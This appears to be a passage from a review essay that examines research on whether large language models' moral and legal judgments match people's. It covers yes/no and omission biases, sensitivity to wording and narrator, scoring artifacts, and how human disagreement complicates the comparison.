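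In the trolley-style dilemmas that Engel and colleagues used, GPT-4 and o3-mini intervened far more often than people did, whereas models looked more passive than people in the other set of dilemmas. The two studies used different models and wording, but generalising from either one would have led to a wrong prediction about the other. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet questions that people had already answered, and also found that agreement differed between everyday, sacrificial and medical dilemmas.

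Cheung and colleagues preregistered their second study, publishing their plan before they collected the data. The preprint reports 490 participants, and the later version 474. They reworded the questions so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. For example, if your roommate needs help while you are on an important call, "Do you leave the call?" and "Do you stay on the call?" ask for the same decision, so the two answers should be opposite. Most of the models tended to answer "no" to both, so their advice reversed when the question was reworded. GPT-4o was the exception in the preprint, and people did not show this tendency.

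A third study, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The models showed both biases again. 404 Media reports that reversing the question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by between 9.8 and 33.7. This suggests that the biases aren't limited to unusual philosophical cases.

If a model leaned towards "no", whoever worded a legal question would have an advantage. An insurer could ask whether the loss is covered, and the policyholder could ask whether it is excluded. But models may not lean the same way on insurance questions, since the largest Llama model that Purushothama and colleagues tested tended to *agree* that a policyholder was not covered. A correction developed on moral dilemmas could therefore make the answers to insurance questions worse.

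### The same dilemmas on models of 2026

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 20 dilemmas. Nineteen of the dilemmas came word for word from the materials of Cheung and colleagues. Huang used paired questions to ask whether the model approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it, and also varied whether the instructions said "yes or no" or "no or yes".

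For each pair, let p₊ be the share of runs in which the model favours a given course when "yes" stands for it, and p₋ the share when "no" stands for it. A consistent model has

p₊ − p₋ = 0.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning switched off, scored −0.91 when the instructions said "yes or no", which means it said yes to about one question in twenty. When they said "no or yes", it scored −0.49. The average, −0.70, measures the model's bias toward the word "no", and half the difference, −0.21, measures its bias toward whichever option comes last.

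A person who neither approves nor opposes could honestly answer "no" to both questions. That doesn't seem to explain Sonnet 4.5's answers, because it showed no clear preference for the negative verdict when it had to write one letter for yes and another for no. It seems to have favored the word "no" itself. The gap shrank by 0.70 when reasoning was turned on.

The newer models don't all lean towards "no". Sonnet 5 leaned slightly towards "yes", and Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had only small biases of any kind. Reasoning did not always improve consistency. GPT-5.4 Mini was almost perfectly consistent without it (0.01) and less so at low (0.19) and high (0.11) settings.

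GPT-5.6 Luna, tested without reasoning, looked nearly consistent on the ordinary pairs (−0.08). But when Huang used letters to stand for the answers and balanced their order and meaning, Luna was 42 percentage points more likely to favour a course when the affirmative answer stood for it. Huang presents this as a hidden bias that an ordinary check would miss. However, when he replaced "approve" and "oppose" with fully reworded questions, closer to those of Cheung and colleagues, the difference fell to between 7 and 13 points, small enough to be chance. The bias may therefore depend more on the approve-or-oppose wording than the 42-point figure suggests.

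*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested omission bias in 13 models with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car, and your friend knows how to kill it painlessly. In one question, the friend waits for your word, and in the other, the friend will go ahead unless you stop them. If you want the deer's suffering to end, you should say yes to giving the word and no to stopping your friend. Saying no both times means choosing not to act, whatever happens to the deer.

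The models answered no both times in 6 percent (GPT-4o) to 55 percent (Gemma 3 12B) of pairs, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18 percent and Grok 4.3 at 12 percent. Lee and colleagues compared model sizes in three families, and the larger model did this less often in each. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49 to 11 percent. These rates are on the high side for moral questions in general, because the researchers kept only dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing philosophers of different schools. On a random sample from the wider pool, the eight main models averaged 17 percent, compared with 30 percent on the selected dilemmas.

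The design has a serious flaw as a measure of omission bias, because "no" is always the answer that means inaction. A model that always answered "no", whatever the question, would get the worst possible score. GPT-4o, the exception to the lean towards "no" in the preprint, has the lowest rate, which is consistent with this worry. Adding questions in which "yes" means inaction, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", would separate omission bias from a bias towards the word "no".

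Sonnet 4.5's habit of saying no carried over only weakly from one study to another. It said no to almost everything when Huang asked whether it approved or opposed, but when Lee and colleagues asked questions in pairs, it said no to both questions in fewer than a fifth of the pairs. Neither study collected new answers from people, so we don't know whether the models of 2026 still prefer inaction more than people do. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, which put dilemmas about self-driving cars to 52 models, found that updates did not necessarily bring a model closer to people.

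### Why agreement is uneven

Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, is the best-supported explanation, at least for omission bias and the lean towards "no". In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained only to predict text, the ordinary chat version, and Centaur, the version trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. Dolan reports that only the chat version had strong biases. All three share a starting point, so the difference must come from later training. Centaur had further training too, which suggests that the cause is the particular training developers give a chatbot rather than further training in general.

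However, that comparison covers only one family of models, and a version that only predicts text might seem unbiased because its answers are closer to random. The comparison would be more convincing if that version's answers also clearly followed the facts of the dilemmas. Fine-tuning is probably not the only cause, since Lee and colleagues found large differences between models of the same family, which presumably had similar fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also increase agreement, as it did for most of the models compared in the insurance study.

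Fame doesn't seem to be the main explanation for the uneven results across the eight experiments, though a model may do well on Knobe's chairman because hundreds of articles discuss him. GPT-4 matched people best on deception, in an experiment that was still an unpublished manuscript. It did poorly on causation, where the main experiment dated from 2017 and many others had repeated its basic finding. Almeida and colleagues conclude that a famous vignette may be enough to produce a match but isn't necessary for one. The causation results suggest that publication alone isn't enough. The cases that Nunes and colleagues wrote after the models' training also count against fame as the main explanation, at least for rules.

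The training text could also matter in a less direct way. Much of what people write about consent is advice, policy or scholarship that urges careful thought. People may seldom write down the ordinary view that a careless "yes" still counts. A model that learned from this text would rate careless consent lower than people do, even if it had never seen an experiment. This explanation fits the consent results, but nobody has tested it.

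Some of the unevenness may also come from how the researchers asked the questions. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that biases in how the options were presented had distorted earlier comparisons between models and people. Just changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' answers. The eight experiments also used different response scales, so a model could have done worse on one topic because of the scale.

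One experiment could distinguish between these explanations. It would need an open model whose developer has released a version from each stage of training. For each of several topics, including consent and causation, researchers would take the published story and write two new ones with the same structure but different people and events. They would give all the stories to a new sample of people and to every version of the model, using several question formats, and compare the sizes of the effects in raw points.

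If fame is the cause, the model's effects should match people's in the published stories but not in the new ones. If fine-tuning is the cause, the early version should match people in both sets of stories, and the chat version should not. If the training text is the cause, the early version should already rate careless consent too low, including in the new stories. If the question format is the cause, the mismatch should shrink or disappear when the model answers in its own words. Huang's study suggests that such answers are practical to score. The models gave a definite decision in 97.5 percent of their free-text responses, and two other models classifying those decisions agreed 99.3 percent of the time.

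The early version would be the hardest to test, because a model that only predicts text often continues a question instead of answering it. Researchers could read its probabilities for each possible answer, as Purushothama and colleagues did, or begin the prompt with a few answered examples. They would have to test the chat version the same way, or they would be comparing question formats again.

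## Is a changed answer a response to the facts or to the wording?

When a model changes its verdict after a researcher edits a case, the cause may be good judgment, bias, sensitivity to wording or chance. Counting changed verdicts doesn't separate these explanations, and it can even hide a real effect. Take a model that answers "covered" in 70 percent of runs, which gives a noise floor of 42 percent. Now suppose an edit raises the share of "covered" answers to 90 percent. The chance that one run before the edit and one run after it disagree is

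0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34.

The edit clearly affected the model's judgment, but the 34 percent flip rate is below the noise floor. A safer method is to estimate the probability of each verdict before and after the edit and take the difference.

### Dilemmas with one thing changed

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) measures changes in this way. It starts from dilemmas by Nino Scherrer and co-authors in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law". In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

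GPT-4o wrote up to three altered versions of each dilemma, and the researchers reviewed them. The consequentialist version spells out the benefits of breaking the rule, for example that killing the leader "could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang". The emotional version adds a recording of the hostages' terrified screams. The relational version makes the hostages your own family. The final set had 302 dilemmas, though not every dilemma suited all three alterations. In November 2025, the researchers gave it to 22 models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

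Their measure is

shift = P(break the rule in the altered case) − P(break the rule in the original case).

Each probability is an average over 60 runs per version, with ten runs for each combination of three ways of asking the question and two orders of the actions. The example below shows the calculation for an invented model and the hostage dilemma. Each number is the count of runs in which the model chose to kill the leader.

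| How the model had to answer | Strangers held hostage | Your family held hostage |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a letter, A or B | 6 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Compare the two actions | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Repeat the chosen action in full | 3 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| **All runs** | **18 of 60 (0.30)** | **27 of 60 (0.45)** |

The shift is 0.45 − 0.30 = +0.15. The model's answers depend heavily on the form of the question, but both figures use the same three forms, so this dependence can't produce the shift unless the forms affect answers differently in the two versions. The model still refuses to kill the leader in most runs, so a count of flipped verdicts would miss the change.

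Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule when the dilemma gave them more reason to, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that rarely broke rules in the original dilemmas changed about as much as the others.

### Which changes moved people, and which moved models

Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, who each saw one version of every dilemma. All three alterations made people more willing to break the rule. The table compares people's average shifts with the models', grouped by developer. The models' figures come from the 108 dilemmas that had all three alterations, so only the order within each row is worth comparing.

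| | Consequences spelled out | Emotional detail | Family or friends affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.083 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| OpenAI | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 0.077 | 0.072 | 0.058 |
| DeepSeek | 0.095 | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| Meta | 0.084 | 0.040 | 0.049 |
| Qwen | 0.129 | 0.058 | 0.031 |
| Mistral | 0.130 | 0.069 | 0.045 |

People's judgments shifted most when the dilemma involved someone close to them, while most models' judgments shifted most when it spelled out the consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, with larger shifts in response to emotion and closeness.

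The order of the human shifts is uncertain, unlike that of the models' shifts, which is fairly secure. The 95 percent intervals for people overlap almost entirely: 0.04 to 0.13 for consequences, 0.04 to 0.18 for emotion and 0.05 to 0.19 for closeness. The participants were unpaid, 86 percent had a European cultural background, and 71 percent were under 35. The instructions told them to go with their gut feeling. The researchers suggest that this favoured emotion and family ties over calculation, and people who had time to think might have put consequences first.

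The study's most important conclusion for a court is that a model can agree with people on the original dilemmas without shifting its answers as they do. OpenHermes 2.5, a small model built on Mistral 7B, matched the human answer on only 35 percent of the original dilemmas. Yet emotional detail tended to shift its answers most on the same dilemmas where it shifted people's answers most, with a correlation of 0.61. GPT-5.1 matched people on 45 percent of the originals, but its three correlations were all close to zero.

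These examples show that agreement with people on the original dilemmas doesn't guarantee agreement on the shifts. The published figures suggest it is still of some use as a guide. Across the 22 models, agreement on the originals correlates at about 0.6 with the average of each model's three correlations. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3, which agreed with people most on the originals, also did well on the shifts.

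Too few people judged the dilemmas to say much about any single model. Each dilemma had four versions, and about 33 people judged each version. At that size, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The effect of consequences on people's judgments varied across the 20 dilemmas by about that much, so most of the variation could be noise. If so, even a model that judged exactly as people do would have had a low correlation with them, because there was little real variation to match. Several hundred people per dilemma would give a much better test.

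### Which of these changes should matter

Even if a model's answer shifts the way people's answers do, the shift may not be a good one. Moral views differ on whether it should matter that the hostages are your family. Many people think we owe more to our families than to strangers, while a strict utilitarian would count every hostage equally. A judge has to be impartial between strangers and relatives, even if hardly anyone else does.

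The other two alterations are harder to classify. The researchers meant to change only what the text emphasises, and readers could already guess that hostages are terrified. But "further crimes by the gang" is arguably a new fact, because the original gives no information about what the gang will do next. A model that changes its answer because of this phrase may be responding reasonably to the facts rather than to the wording.

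The paper acknowledges that it had no control for irrelevant edits. The consequentialist versions are about ten words longer than the originals, and all the additions favour breaking the rule. If adding ten words about the weather had moved the models by 3 points, a shift of 10 points would be weaker evidence that they were responding to the facts. Averaging over question forms doesn't solve this, because the extra words appear in every form.

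Some individual cases suggest a difference in judgment. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, spelling out the harm shifted people's answers moderately but completely reversed some models' answers. When a dilemma contained an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were at risk, all three alterations shifted people's answers a lot and models' answers hardly at all. The researchers think training to follow instructions may explain this. In a legal model, such resistance to change could be a virtue or a serious defect, depending on whether the order was lawful.

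Sauter and Schirmer also found a way to raise or lower the sensitivity in one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded its internal activity on pairs of original and altered dilemmas, averaged the differences, and added or subtracted that average while the model was answering. Subtracting it reduced the shifts to around zero or below, and adding it enlarged them, while scores on general tests fell by 1 to 3 points. They suggest that muting the sensitivity might be useful in a legal system. That makes sense for a victim's screams, if they are legally irrelevant, but much less sense for consequences, which a judge applying a standard often has to weigh.

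### Reddit disputes with small edits

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) test the kind of irrelevant edits that the dilemma study lacked. They collected 2,939 posts made in the first three months of 2025 on the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways. Four other models then gave one of five verdicts on who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, everyone, no one, or not enough information to judge.

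Three of the rewrites were surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Two were in a group the researchers call "point of view". The other six added remarks meant to sway the verdict. The researchers also ran the original posts three times to estimate how much the verdicts vary when the wording stays the same.

| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Changed point of view |
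|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| **All four** | **8.3%** | **7.5%** | **24.3%** |

The researchers conclude that flip rates from surface edits mostly fall within the noise, and that those from changes in point of view clearly exceed it. The second conclusion holds for every model, but the first is doubtful because the noise floor and the flip rate measure different things. The noise floor here is the share of posts on which three runs did not all agree, while the flip rate compares one new run with the most common verdict of those three.

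Suppose a model gives its usual verdict on a post 95 percent of the time and one other verdict the rest of the time. Three runs will fail to agree in

1 − 0.95³ − 0.05³ = 0.14,

or 14 percent of trials. A fourth run on the unedited post will differ from the most common verdict only about 6 percent of the time. A like-for-like noise floor would therefore be well below the published one. GPT-4.1's flip rate of 7.3 percent for surface edits is almost twice even the published floor, so those edits probably do affect its verdicts a little. DeepSeek's rate is below its own floor, which is a sign that the two figures aren't comparable.

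Some surface edits may also have removed relevant facts. In a dispute about body image, the rewriting model deleted the sentence giving the narrator's height and weight, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. Two reviewers agreed that all 100 rewrites they checked kept the core conflict, but a rewrite can do that and still omit a relevant fact.

Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one flipped far more often than verdicts that blamed the other party. Verdicts also flipped more often on posts where a model's answers were already inconsistent. An average flip rate is therefore a poor guide to close cases, which are the ones a court would be most likely to ask about.

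### Who is telling the story

Most of the instability behind the 24.3 percent figure appears without any change of narrator, so calling it an effect of point of view is misleading. One of the two rewrites keeps the story in the first person but removes the forum's slang, replaces "Am I the asshole?" with "Am I at fault?", and changes the answer labels to match. That rewrite alone flipped 21.3 percent of verdicts. The third-person rewrite, which also changes the question and labels, flipped 27.3 percent.

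A model that gives different answers when asked whether someone is "at fault" and whether they are "an asshole" may be using both terms correctly rather than being unstable, since the terms differ in meaning. Someone who forgets to pass on a message is at fault, but few people would call them an asshole for it. The same problem arises in law, where "careless", "negligent" and "liable" also mean different things.

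A remaining question is whether a model should ignore who is telling the story. In one post, the narrator, who wants to keep a chair, claims that an ex-boyfriend "said keep the chair" after they broke up. The neutral version says that the partner told the main person to keep it, which presents the claim as an established fact. A model should treat the two versions differently, as a judge would. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that even their careful rewrites can change morally relevant cues.

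Among the verdicts on the narrator's blame that changed with the point of view, 1,852 moved towards blame and 1,254 towards clearing the narrator. If models were making this sensible allowance for a narrator's partiality, we would expect the reverse, because a neutral account should make the narrator's story more credible. The pattern looks more like a tendency to side with whoever is speaking, which weakens when the narrator is no longer the speaker. The evidence is only suggestive, because the neutral version also drops some of the narrator's excuses, and the count includes the first-person rewrite.

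Other work supports the idea that models favor the person whose position they are told to take. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick judge the same dilemmas from three positions, on a scale where higher scores are kinder to the narrator. GPT-4o's average was 2.72 as an outside observer, 3.30 when told to imagine being the narrator, and 1.82 when told to imagine being the narrator's opponent. Llama's scores were in the same order. The facts were identical in all three positions, so the differences can't be a response to evidence.

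In one of the Reddit disputes, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models at first blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across all the posts, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, whereas a model that always favoured the speaker would have blamed the narrator less often. The man's confidence might suggest a domineering character, but it isn't evidence about what happened over the tea. Criminal courts similarly consider remorse in sentencing but not in deciding guilt.

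*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses a cleaner design. A model rewrites a Reddit post in the third person, with instructions to keep every material fact and add none. The rewritten post ends with "Did Person A act wrongly?" Another model then checks whether the answers to the two versions assign fault for the act in the same way. It ignores differences in sympathy, tone and length, so a kinder opening sentence doesn't count as a different verdict. It would still help to write "Person A says that" before anything the other side might dispute, so that the rewrite doesn't present one side's claims as facts.

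Point of view affects other judgments too. In *ABHBench* (2026), models play an android that must decide whether to shoot, and rewriting the prompts in the third person changed their decisions. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models became harder to persuade when they judged a debate as observers. This change also brought them closer to the human pattern on most of the text features where they had differed from people, but further from it on reply length. So there is no neutral point of view that every test should use.

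None of this shows that people would do better, because no one gave the rewritten Reddit posts to human judges. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that order and wording also shift human moral judgments, and says it is unsettled whether they shift models' judgments more.

### Changing only the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the text the same and changed how they asked for a verdict. They compared three structured protocols that each made the model choose from fixed labels. In the first, the model gave its verdict and then an explanation, and in the second, it explained first. The third moved the same instructions to the system prompt, the part of a chat that developers use for standing instructions. On 1,200 original and rewritten posts, verdicts from the structured protocols matched only 67.6 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0.55.

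That figure exaggerates what an ordinary user would see. The researchers chose the posts so that each of the four main verdicts made up a quarter of the sample. In the full set, 56 percent of verdicts blamed the other party, and that verdict was the most stable. On the 100 unedited posts in the sample, pairs of protocols agreed 72 to 78 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement must be chance, and the sample contains many of the posts on which chance matters most. But moving an instruction adds no information about the dispute, so none of this variation can be good judgment.

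Extended reasoning made verdicts only slightly more consistent across protocols. All three protocols produced the same verdict for 69.2 percent of posts when Claude 3.7 reasoned first and 67.8 percent when it didn't. For DeepSeek, the figures were 61.3 percent with the reasoning model R1 and 58.6 percent with V3. Newer models may be more consistent, and repeating this part of the study with them would be cheap.

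The largest change came from removing the instructions. The models then received only the post and answered in their own words, and 55 percent of verdicts differed from the structured ones. Some of that difference came from errors by another model, which sorted the free answers into the five verdicts. On a sample of the answers, it agreed with one human rater 48 percent of the time and with another 56 percent, while the raters agreed with each other 68 percent of the time. It often recorded no verdict where a person would have seen one. The sorting was much more reliable when the only question was whether an answer blamed the narrator.

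### When the scoring creates the disagreement

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that errors of this kind explain much of the sensitivity to wording that other researchers report. They gave seven models six sets of test questions, each in twelve wordings, and scored the answers in two ways. In the traditional, rigid method, a program compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options in multiple-choice questions, and for most other questions it looked for an answer in the expected form. In the alternative method, a second model read each answer and decided whether it meant the same as the correct one.

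On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small Google model, ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the twelve wordings under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model scored the answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent across wordings, with the average correlation between rankings under two different wordings rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

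People checked a sample of 300 questions and mostly agreed with the model that read the answers. For 73 percent of the questions, the answer was right under all twelve wordings or wrong under all twelve. For the other 27 percent, whether the answer was right depended on the wording. On the graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48 percent. The wording may matter more where the model is less sure of the answer.

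Part of this criticism applies to moral and legal questions, because a scoring program can misclassify an answer whether or not a correct answer exists. The insurance study read the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which resembles the scoring that Hua and colleagues found unreliable, so some of its flips may come from the scoring. The Reddit study is less vulnerable, except in its free answers, because the models otherwise had to write one of five labels.

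The reassuring half of the result is harder to apply to moral questions, because all six tests have answer keys. If a model has learned which gas plants absorb, it will give the same answer to twelve wordings of the question. Wording can affect its answer more when it has no firm position, as it might not on whether a man should question his girlfriend's tea. The method also records only whether an answer is right, so a model that moved from one wrong answer to another would count as stable. Without a key, researchers would have to compare the answers with each other, and every change of verdict would count as instability.

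### Questions without an agreed answer

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested the difference directly. They gave models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families three sets of questions with fixed answers and three sets about politics and values. They varied the wording, spelling, layout, labels and order of the options, and set the temperature to zero. For each question and each type of change, they calculated

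consistency = (times the model gave its most common answer) / (number of versions).

Average consistency was 0.849 for questions with fixed answers and 0.787 for questions about values. Changing the order of the options lowered consistency by far the most, to 0.485 and 0.328 respectively.

Those last two figures are hard to believe. One of the fixed-answer sets was the school science test that Hua and colleagues used, on which small models from all four families got more than 80 percent right. A model that finds the right answer that often, wherever it appears in the list, can't have a consistency near 0.485 on that test. The low figures may be because the analysis compared letters instead of the options they stood for. Kamal and colleagues describe translating relabelled answers back to their original meaning, but they don't describe doing the same for reordered ones. If they didn't, a model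 that chose the same option after it moved from A to D would be counted as inconsistent.

Without the option-order results, the averages are 0.91 for questions with fixed answers and 0.86 for questions about values. For paraphrases alone, they are 0.94 and 0.89. The lack of an agreed answer seems to make a model more sensitive to wording, but only by about five points in these tests. The study used forced choices, so it doesn't show how much the gap would shrink if people read full answers.

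Answers about concrete cases may vary less with wording than answers to abstract questions about values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared five wordings of each task. Scores on a standard values questionnaire varied by 9.3 percent of their average, and decisions in described situations by 2.5 percent. This is encouraging for research with vignettes, although an average can stay the same while individual verdicts flip in both directions. The yes-or-no tests described earlier are also a reason for caution. Huang points out that nobody can interpret a difference in values if an equivalent format would reverse it.

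The most encouraging results come from newer models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,000 short cases and asked them to list the morally relevant features. They then added distractions, such as an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat about something else. They scored how similar the lists were in meaning, with 1 for identical, much as Arbel and Hoffman had done for causes of flooding.

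The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but had little effect on what those features were. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. Unrelated cases are a weak baseline, however. Only a comparison with two lists for the same undisturbed case would show how much of the remaining difference was chance. A model could also pass by listing "harm, fairness and honesty" every time, and the researchers accept that stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but doesn't prove it.

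They think the same method would work for legal reasoning, where biographical or stylistic details shouldn't change a competent assessment. For a court, the method would need to cover verdicts as well as features. Two judges can agree that a driver was speeding, that the road was empty and that a passenger needed a hospital, and still disagree about whether the driver took reasonable care. Similarly, a model could list the same features before and after an irrelevant edit but weigh them differently and reach the opposite verdict.

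## Which people are the standard, and how much do they disagree?

People also weigh the same facts differently, so there is often no single human answer for a model to match. Suppose 70 percent of people say that installing a trampoline counts as landscaping and 30 percent say that it doesn't. Two people picked at random will both say yes 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both say no 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they will agree 58 percent of the time. A model that always says yes will agree with a random person 70 percent of the time, more often than two people agree with each other, even though it never gives the answer that 30 percent of people would give.

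Researchers have often treated agreement between people as the most a machine could achieve, but *Counting on Consensus* (2026) cites work in which models equalled or exceeded it. On a yes-or-no question, a model can exceed human agreement without much insight, by always giving the more common answer.

The table compares two invented models on the landscaping question.

| | Agreement with a random person | Agreement with the majority | Gap between its share of "yes" and people's |
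|---|---|---|---|
| Model that always says yes | 70% | 100% | 30 points |
| Model that says yes in 70 percent of runs | 58% | 70% | 0 points |

The second model reproduces public opinion exactly, but both agreement scores rank it below the model that ignores the minority.

Even a small panel flatters the first model. If three people judge each case and the researcher keeps the answer that at least two of them give, that answer is "yes" with a probability of

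0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

The model's score rises from 70 to 78 percent even though its answers stay the same. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured the same effect on real texts that three people had labelled. Scoring models against the majority label instead of each person's label raised Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, by 0.08 on average.

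If the 30 percent who disagreed simply misread the question, a model should ignore them. Researchers could check for this by asking the same people again some weeks later, because people who guessed will often change their answers, while people who understand the word differently usually won't. Most studies ask each person only once, so researchers can't distinguish the two groups.

### Matching the majority or matching the spread

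Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared the full range of answers instead of the majority's. They took 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, together with 51,776 individual verdicts from its users. A model first reworded the posts to make them harder to recognise. The researchers then asked each model about each dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts, and calculated

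gap = | share of people who answer "acceptable" − share of runs that answer "acceptable" |.

The average gap between models and people was 0.25 for the best GPT models, 0.28 for Claude models and 0.22 for a panel that pooled several models. The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. On dilemmas that split people about evenly, the gap rose to 0.34 for the GPT models and about 0.3 for the panel, much larger than a coin toss would have produced. It rose because even the best models often gave one verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

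Some of the gap is due to chance. Each dilemma had 32 human verdicts on average, and two samples of 32 from an evenly divided population would typically differ by about 0.1, which leaves most of the 0.34 unexplained. The reliance on Reddit users is a greater weakness. They choose which posts to answer and can read earlier replies, so their verdicts aren't a survey of the public. But *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) also found that models gave one recommendation on cases that divided people, in decisions about which patient should receive a transplant.

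A model can also closely estimate the share of people who say yes to each question and still be wrong about which questions are more disputed. In an example from *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), 33 percent of people say yes to one question and 40 percent to another. A model that estimates 40 and 33 percent is off by only 7 points on each, but it wrongly ranks the first question as more divisive. A model that estimates 15 and 40 percent is further off on average, but it correctly ranks the second as more divisive. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts* that asking a model to estimate these shares directly captures human disagreement better than asking it the question repeatedly.

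American law sometimes makes disagreement itself relevant, even though a court has to rule for one side. As Jaeger notes in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), when reasonable minds could differ about whether someone took reasonable care, the jury decides. Courts also commonly read a truly ambiguous clause in an insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it. In both situations a judge needs to know whether people split 55 to 45 or 95 to 5, which a model that always gives the majority's answer can't show.

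### Twenty-five reasonable amounts

The study by Patel and colleagues is the most direct test of whether models reproduce this kind of disagreement about a legal standard. It covers 25 quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat and how many weeks late a building project may run. Thirteen come from an earlier survey by the law professor Kevin Tobia. About half of the 500 participants gave the reasonable amount and the other half gave the ideal amount, so the models' answers can be compared with those of only about 250 people. The researchers collected the ideal amounts to see whether models leaned towards them, but they report no test of this.

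They asked 26 models from Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI for the reasonable amounts, 20 times each at a temperature of 1. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the newest.

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models' answers track people's fairly well. On construction delays and inappropriate comments by a coworker, they found no difference with any of their three statistical tests. On 19 of the 25 questions, the models' answers tended to be higher or lower than people's, but the tendency was extreme on only four. The tests also overstate how certain these differences are, because they treat 20 answers from one model as answers from 20 separate respondents.

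The table gives the median answers on the questions where the researchers see a lean towards the government or corporations.

| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 15 |
| Wait before a criminal trial (weeks) | 6 | 12 |
| GPS tracking of a suspect without a warrant (weeks) | 1 | 2 |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal (days) | 10 | 90 |
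| Car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Likelihood that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors (months) | 6 | 12 |

Patel and colleagues write that no average was wildly different from people's, but that is hard to accept when the two averages are 10 and 90 days. They call the lean preliminary, and some of their other results point the opposite way. The models set lower limits than people did on what a city could charge for a permit to demonstrate, on cost overruns in a building contract and on data breaches at technology companies. The pollution question is also unclear. If it is about how much risk of repeated pollution is acceptable, the models' answer of 30 percent is stricter on companies than people's 50 percent.

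Some of these differences may reflect actual law rather than sympathy for the powerful. The instructions asked for a "legally reasonable quantity" in a legal setting. Federal law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final removal order, and the models' median for detention was also 90 days. California presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice from a landlord, and almost all of the models' answers to the landlord question were 24 hours. Patel and colleagues doubt that the training data contains answers to their questions, but it probably does for these two. A model that recalled the rules would give answers closer to enacted law than to lay opinion, and a court could easily mistake those answers for lay opinion.

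The models' answers also varied less than people's on most questions. The researchers list the median distance from the middle answer for 22 of the questions, and it was smaller for models on 13, the same on four and larger on five. On the price of a permit to demonstrate, that distance was $75 for people and zero for models, because at least half of the models answered exactly $50. On the detention question, it was larger for models, at 60 days compared with 8 for people. The figures pool 26 models, so a wide spread can mean that the models disagree with each other. Someone who asked only one model would probably see much less variety.

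### What trimming outliers does to the comparison

Before comparing the answers, Patel and colleagues removed extreme ones with a standard rule. Let Q₁ be the value below which a quarter of the answers fall, and Q₃ the value above which a quarter fall. The rule keeps answers between

Q₁ − 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁) and Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁).

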